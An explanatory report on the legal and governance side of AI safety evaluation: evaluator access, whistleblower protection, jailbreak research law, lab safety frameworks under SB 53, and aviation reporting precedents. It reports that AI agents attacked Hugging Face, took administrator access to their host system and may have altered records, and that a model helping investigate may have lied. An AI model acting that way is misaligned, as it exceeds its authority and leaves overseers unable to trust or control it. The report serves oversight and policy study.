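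5. The lawyer reviews the hold every three months. When it ends, the lab deletes everything past its date within 30 days and records that it has done so.

Setting the deletion dates before the tests begin makes it harder for an opponent to argue that the lab deleted a transcript because its contents looked bad. This works only if there is a plausible engineering reason for the dates. A 24-hour limit on red-team messages would draw the same criticism that judges made of Google's disappearing chats. The schedule also gives little protection to a lab already in court over the subject it is testing, as OpenAI is over violent users. Such a lab should probably copy the transcripts into the hold store from the first day.

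## What legal limits do outside evaluators and employees face?

A lab that keeps good safety records still decides which outsiders can read them. Evaluators it invites work under contracts that limit what they can see and publish, and employees who tell those evaluators too much can lose their jobs. Researchers it hasn't invited have to test its products from outside, and they risk breaking its terms of service or even criminal law by doing so.

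### The METR and Redwood investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

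The investigation was originally planned as a single two-day visit. During that visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit, they also had 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its findings would have been based on a smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

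OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, or ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI added one of the seven questions, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR concluded that it probably had, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires.

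OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model. METR says the public version is missing nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it points out in the text.

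METR attributes most of its uncertainty to the size of the incident. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. The investigators couldn't question the other model because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access even for OpenAI's own researchers.

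The date limit also weakened a finding about the period the investigators did cover. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to its host system. The investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, so they couldn't check whether agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it.

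### Objections to the terms

In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited The New York Times in complaining that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and supplied data on only a single week (Blumenthal, 2026). The agreed period was 18 days, but his claim about the data was close to right. He also asked whether OpenAI had given METR any data about nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website, where OpenAI's agents had apparently left them over several weeks.

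OpenAI told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software hosting the message board that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts supported the second date, but checking the first was outside the investigators' remit. These dates are sensible limits for a study of one attack, but much less suitable for finding out how often OpenAI loses control of its agents, which is what Blumenthal was asking.

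An evaluator's independence also depends on whether the lab will invite it back. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging labs from bringing in outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This pressure didn't require a threat from OpenAI, because a lab that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time. Whistleblower laws generally don't treat that choice as retaliation.

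### Access for embedded assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, offer considerably less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

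Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR found that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. The November terms are stricter on this point than the August ones, under which METR could publish a good deal about the research model.

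Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the programme, but notes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

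The limits on assessors' conversations with employees have drawn the most specific criticism. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

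OpenAI also has legal reasons to control these conversations. A company can lose its rights in a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statements about her work as evidence against her employer, so a researcher's offhand remark to Apollo could be used in a lawsuit. A plaintiff can also subpoena the assessor's notes.

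OpenAI has a different reason for wanting time before publication, which is to fix what assessors find. It included that time in the principles for assessors it issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker.

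### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

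Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

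The other two cases concern different conduct. The letter says Balesni kept his managers informed about his work with other companies on monitorability commitments and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information about a less monitorable model design to the press.

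Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. Whoever is right, an employee who gets a question from an evaluator may not know which answers are safe. OpenAI says the three researchers broke rules it considers clear, but it hasn't said publicly which acts broke them. By the researchers' account, conduct that was normal during the summer became grounds for dismissal in the autumn. Employees face less uncertainty if the internal memo OpenAI sent them about the dismissals explained the limits precisely.

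METR asked OpenAI how it had selected the transcripts. The answer included a list of search terms, some of which named outside companies that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. METR needed the answer to judge whether its sample was biased, and it left those names out of its report. An engineer who isn't sure whether she can share such a list will probably ask a lawyer, because she could lose her job by guessing wrong, while a quick answer would mostly benefit other people. If the lawyer takes a week to reply, a team on a two-day visit will already have left.

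Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules could still be strict. A company might forbid any discussion of training methods. Researchers would object to some limits, but they would at least know what they could discuss without risking dismissal.

### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

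The act also limits who can receive the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, somebody with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Contracted evaluators aren't on the list, so technical discussion with METR or Apollo is almost certainly unprotected. Most of it would also fail the content test, because an explanation of how somebody compiled a dataset doesn't normally reveal a catastrophic danger.

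Suppose an engineer at one of the largest labs learns that her team switched off a monitor for a week, contrary to the lab's published safety framework. This violates SB 53, so the act protects her if she tells her manager or the attorney general, but not if she tells an embedded assessor. Telling the assessor may also breach her confidentiality agreement.

If she tells both and the lab fires her, the conversation with the assessor could hurt her case. She would have to show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. An unauthorised conversation with an outsider is the sort of reason it would offer. In their letter, the three researchers describe contacts with evaluators, other companies and OpenAI's leadership, but they don't mention a report to a regulator.

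Other laws leave much the same gap. California's general whistleblower statute covers a wider range of employees and legal violations, but it too protects disclosures to government or to people inside the company who can act on them. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially reports a suspected violation to an official or a lawyer. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further by covering contractors and protecting some disclosures to the public, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

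SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, and its policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. These channels suit somebody who already believes something is seriously wrong, but they are little use to a researcher who has an odd result and wants an outside expert's opinion before deciding whether it matters.

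### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers can also test a model without the lab's help by opening an ordinary account. This avoids redactions, but the lab's terms of service usually forbid bypassing its safeguards, which red-teamers try to do. A lab could sue for breach of contract but is much more likely to close the account. For example, the image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its model reproduced stills from films.

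The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-intrusion law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it carries criminal penalties. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. A researcher who uses her own account to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice therefore probably isn't violating the act. Her legal position would be weaker if she came back under another name after the lab had banned her and sent a letter telling her to stop. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by continuing to use them after receiving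 such a letter.

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every successful jailbreak prompt as a separate act, a researcher who found 5,000 of them would owe at least $1 million.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from this rule every three years. In October 2024 it declined to recommend one for research into bias and other trustworthiness problems in generative AI. It took the concerns seriously but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans, not from section 1201. The million-dollar claim therefore looks unlikely, but the researcher still faces the same terms of service and risk of a ban.

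In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had already asked AI companies for two commitments to address those obstacles. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Because companies worried that criminals would pose as researchers, the paper suggested letting trusted outsiders such as universities vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Account bans were the more practical problem, since researchers can't finish a study without access, even if they are protected from lawsuits.

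In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, published a standard version of this idea, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, promises not to take legal action over it, and waives conflicting terms of service. Authorisation protects researchers more than a promise not to sue, because a prosecutor will also struggle to show that access the company permitted was unauthorised. But the framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

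### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

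According to AiSeek's automated news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had closed off the access the same day.

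Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found, which a thief wouldn't normally do, but its agents had also got into real employees' private records. A tester often has to open something to prove that a weakness is real, but one record is usually enough. An agent working quickly might open hundreds before a person checks on it, so before starting its agents, a company has to limit how many records they can open.

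Companies that invite outsiders to look for security flaws usually authorise some kinds of testing and exclude others. If Cathedral did anything that Anthropic hadn't authorised, that part of its work may legally have been unauthorised access, even if its intentions were good. Other companies' software was also involved, and Anthropic can't necessarily give permission to test a supplier's computers. HackerOne's framework would have been little help even if Anthropic had adopted it, because the systems were ordinary business software.

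The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research covers only people who access a computer solely for that purpose and in a way designed to avoid harm. Cathedral is a business that benefits from publicity, and Tangermann links it to Musk, who owns a competitor of Anthropic. Neither fact proves bad faith, because many honest researchers want to be paid or to embarrass a company into fixing its security. The policy also doesn't prevent Anthropic from suing.

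The most useful evidence would be any rules Anthropic had for outside testers at the time and a complete log of what the agents opened. The case for calling the work good-faith research would be strong if the agents stopped after the first salary record and Cathedral reported it within the hour. If they went on to open several hundred, Cathedral would have to explain why they opened the rest.

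## Do binding safety commitments lead labs to promise less?

Binding commitments probably make labs more careful about what they put in legally enforceable documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a framework for legal compliance separate from their voluntary safety policy. Several labs have weakened their promises to pause dangerous work, but competition explains that at least as well as the law does. This matters to outsiders because they see little of a lab's internal work and have to judge the lab partly by whether it keeps its word.

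### How a promise becomes enforceable

Until recently, a lab that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lists ten topics a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the act doesn't set a standard for how good that approach must be. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

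A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A false or misleading statement about compliance carries the same maximum penalty, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. That exception doesn't cover the breach itself, so a lab that honestly misreads its framework could avoid a penalty for saying it complied and still owe one for failing to comply. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

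A broken public promise can also count as deception under consumer law, as California alleges against OpenAI, and SB 53 still allows such claims. Consumer law covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal frameworks, but courts often dismiss claims based on vague boasts because they consider them "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

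The framework duty faced its first public test within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which a model might, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company applied this level as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. The model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

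When a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards address the risk that the model, while working inside OpenAI, might sabotage research or get around the company's monitoring. The Midas Project says OpenAI didn't have the misalignment safeguards in place.

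OpenAI's system card largely supports the group's factual claims. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. But it argued that it didn't need misalignment safeguards for this model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model had not shown such autonomy.

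The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report about misalignment. On OpenAI's reading, a model without autonomy would never need a report, so there would be almost no occasion to make that argument.

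Still, the ambiguity predates this dispute. An independent review from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the High level in cybersecurity "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

If OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale without the safeguards, the answer depends on how one reads the condition and on what the model could do:

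| | Model had long-range autonomy | Model lacked long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore needs to be right about both the wording and the model. It admits it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed the model might be a High cyber risk because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't rule that out either.

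The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement case over the release appears to have followed by early December 2026, so no court has decided what the condition means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and applying that rule here would hurt OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges may hesitate to impose a penalty for breaking an unclear rule.

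### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two labs build identical monitoring systems that take 20 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent. One lab promises in its framework to stop such an agent within five minutes. The other promises monitoring "appropriate to the level of risk". The first lab has broken its framework, and the second almost certainly hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous.

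A lawyer at the first lab would sensibly recommend the second lab's wording. Adopting it wouldn't change the monitoring at first, but the engineers would lose a target they could cite when asking for the money to meet it, and outsiders would lose a standard they could check. The incentive to drop a target is stronger when the lab isn't sure it can meet it, as is often the case with the most important safeguards.

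A penalty of $1 million is small for a company the size of OpenAI. The publicity might cost it more, and a finding that it broke its framework could help plaintiffs in other lawsuits.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their wording

In May 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53. It is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and the company's legal department oversees updates to it. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

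The new framework has three tiers of cyber risk. The middle tier closely follows the old definition of High, but OpenAI no longer attaches misalignment safeguards to it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for all its covered models. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". A complaint like the Midas Project's would be much harder to bring under this framework.

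In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". It substantially revised the voluntary policy on 24 February 2026.

Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old version implied that Anthropic would stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language and turned some of its stricter commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing its models. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on overall risk, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments".

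| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models at the highest risk level | "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards (voluntary framework, 2025) | Won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" (legal framework, 2026) |
| OpenAI: outside testing | "will work with third-parties" if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
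| Anthropic: catastrophic risk | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Will "strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry |

The OpenAI rows compare two documents that are both still in use, so they show what the company left out of the legal framework rather than what it has abandoned. The Anthropic row shows a real retreat, but a smaller one than it appears, because since its second version the old policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones.

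Other labs have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, found in its most recent AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, KQED reports. The finding doesn't show why they did so.

### Did the law cause the changes?

Some of the loosening came too early for SB 53 to have caused it. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in 2024. In April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI said it would consider releasing models it rated as high risk if it had taken appropriate precautions. It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). In the same revision, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable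 safeguards, though it promised to announce this and to stay more protective than the rival.

These changes suggest that the labs were responding to competition. They might also have been anticipating regulation, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024 and the EU was drafting its code of practice. But competition is a much better explanation for a clause that depends on what rivals do.

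Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits a legal explanation, but the change probably did little to reduce Anthropic's exposure under the act, because the company had already assigned SB 53 compliance to a different document. It may have reduced the risk of a consumer claim, because an unkept promise in a voluntary policy can still mislead the public.

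Anthropic gave other reasons. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that specifying safeguards for distant capability levels had proved "overly rigid". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the highest security standards aren't currently possible. A lab that promised such a standard in 2023 may have since learned that it can't keep the promise, regardless of the law.

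Thresholds can distort a lab's judgement even when no law enforces them. Anthropic acknowledged that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Legal penalties make this worse by adding the risk of a fine.

OpenAI's conduct since the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports the explanation that labs changed their technical judgement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It said it needed a broader approach than the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it declared that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the first model to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).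 The 2025 framework promised a halt at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads but let others continue under stricter security. Whether it kept the promise depends on when its new safeguards counted as "specified", which OpenAI largely decides for itself.

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence about its legal motives. A lab is unlikely to announce that it deleted a promise because it feared being sued, since a plaintiff would quote the announcement. Anthropic's silence about liability therefore doesn't rule it out as a motive. OpenAI's statement that it designed its new framework around baseline legal requirements is more informative, because a company gains little by making its safety document sound minimal.

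Even so, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to write a separate document. California and the EU define the covered models and risks differently from the Preparedness Framework, and one document for both jurisdictions is easier to maintain. Earlier drafts could show whether lawyers removed commitments from the separate document, but OpenAI has not published any. On the public evidence, the law probably influenced what labs put in their binding documents, while competition and experience better explain the weaker promises to pause.

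### General answers about training data

California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires labs to disclose facts rather than keep promises. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their generative models, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The legislature didn't specify how detailed the summary must be. The law has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

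*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the training data summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". When a law doesn't say how much detail it requires, companies have little reason to volunteer more. Here, though, the companies also had a strong motive to keep their data sources secret from competitors, apart from any fear of liability.

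xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued instead. It argues that the act takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague. Its rivals' general summaries weaken the trade secret claim, as Sokhansanj points out. If the attorney general accepts them, xAI will struggle to show that compliance means giving away anything valuable.

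A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge applied an intermediate level of First Amendment review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and wants it to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California wants a more lenient test than the one the judge used. The appeal was pending in July, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

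If xAI wins a broad ruling, SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework could be vulnerable too. SB 53 is easier to defend on trade secrets because it lets developers redact them. But American courts are generally more willing to let governments compel facts than opinions, and while a training-data summary is mostly factual, a framework also contains judgements about which risks are acceptable.

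### The case for modest promises

Weaker promises don't necessarily leave the public less safe. Williams and Freund reacted badly to Anthropic's revision at first, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a commitment it wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

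As a hypothetical example, suppose an ambitious promise would prevent 80% of some expected harm if kept, but the lab has only a 30% chance of keeping it. On average, it prevents 24% of the harm. A modest promise would prevent only 40% if kept, but if enforcement raises the chance of compliance to 90%, it prevents 36% on average. If nobody checks and the chance is only 50%, the modest promise prevents 20%, which is less than the ambitious one.

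California has little means of checking compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify it, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators dropped the requirement. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific framework and a candid system card.

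SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to withdraw a binding promise unnoticed, because the lab has to publish and justify any material change. Anthropic cited this as a benefit of the law, saying that labs couldn't later abandon such commitments "quietly". The law doesn't protect promises in a separate voluntary policy this way.

A legislature can also set minimum content for safety commitments, which stops labs from choosing the easiest promises. This has already broadened what OpenAI covers. Its voluntary framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal framework uses California's lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, but its legal framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code requires developers to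 consider. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so the rules have made it address the subject without committing it to much.

To get a firmer commitment, legislators would have to require specific conduct, such as monitoring every test in which an agent can run code. A lab couldn't avoid that duty by writing a vaguer framework, and a duty to monitor is less exposed to a free-speech challenge than a duty to publish. But it is hard to choose a rule that will still make sense for later models. For this reason, Anthropic wants any federal law to avoid locking in particular technical methods, although a rule could require a lab to detect and stop an escaped agent without specifying how.

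## How do other industries protect safety reports?

Other industries mostly protect a safety report by limiting who can use it against the person or company that made it, while letting others prove the underlying facts in other ways. Suppose a nurse misreads a pump and gives a patient ten times the right dose. Under US federal law, the hospital can write an analysis of the mistake for a patient safety organisation and keep that analysis out of court. But the hospital can't withhold the medical chart that records the dose, and the patient's lawyers can question the nurse under oath.

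Five US laws and programs offer some protection to people and organizations that report or fix problems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards in flying. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports of medical errors, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence.

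| Arrangement | Who reports, and to whom | What the reporter must do | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation system | Pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else, to NASA | To avoid a penalty, report within 10 days and have no violation in the previous five years | Crimes and accidents; the penalty waiver also excludes deliberate violations and incompetence |
| Patient safety act | Hospitals, doctors and other providers, to a patient safety organisation | Prepare the material for that organisation and keep it in a separate system | Medical and billing records, and anything kept for another purpose; evidence of a crime, if a judge agrees |
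| Cybersecurity act | Companies and other bodies, to each other or to the government | Remove irrelevant personal data and secure what they share | Price-fixing, and exchanging customer lists or competitive plans |
| EPA audit policy | Companies, to the EPA | Disclose within 21 days, normally fix the problem within 60, and prevent a repeat | Serious harm, imminent danger and repeat violations |
| Rule 407 | Nobody has to report | Make the repair | Changes made before the injury |

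### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

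The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. The space agency NASA receives the reports, because the FAA expected people to reveal more if they could stay anonymous. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and keeps no copy. The FAA won't ask for the reports and can't use them in enforcement, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

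The FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from another source, such as radar data. Suppose a controller notices that a pilot has flown at the wrong altitude. The FAA can find that the pilot broke the rules, but if she reported the mistake to NASA in time and meets the other conditions, it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She can prove that she reported it with the part of the form that NASA returns to her. If she describes a crime or an accident, however, NASA passes the report to the authorities with her name on it.

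These rules restrict only the FAA. A reporter's main protection from a private lawsuit is that NASA removes the identifying details and destroys the original report after analysing it.

A different rule covers accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* distinguishes the Board's report, which gives the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which a plaintiff can use. A lawyer can therefore show a jury the investigators' measurements of a cracked rotor blade, but needs an expert to explain why it cracked.

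Experts also have to be careful about relying on NTSB reports. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

The Board is an independent agency, so the rule on its reports doesn't protect a company's own account of an accident. Railroads get more protection. They have to file accident reports with the government, and the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using those reports in a lawsuit for damages. An AI developer that reports a critical safety incident under SB 53 has no such protection.

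### Hospitals

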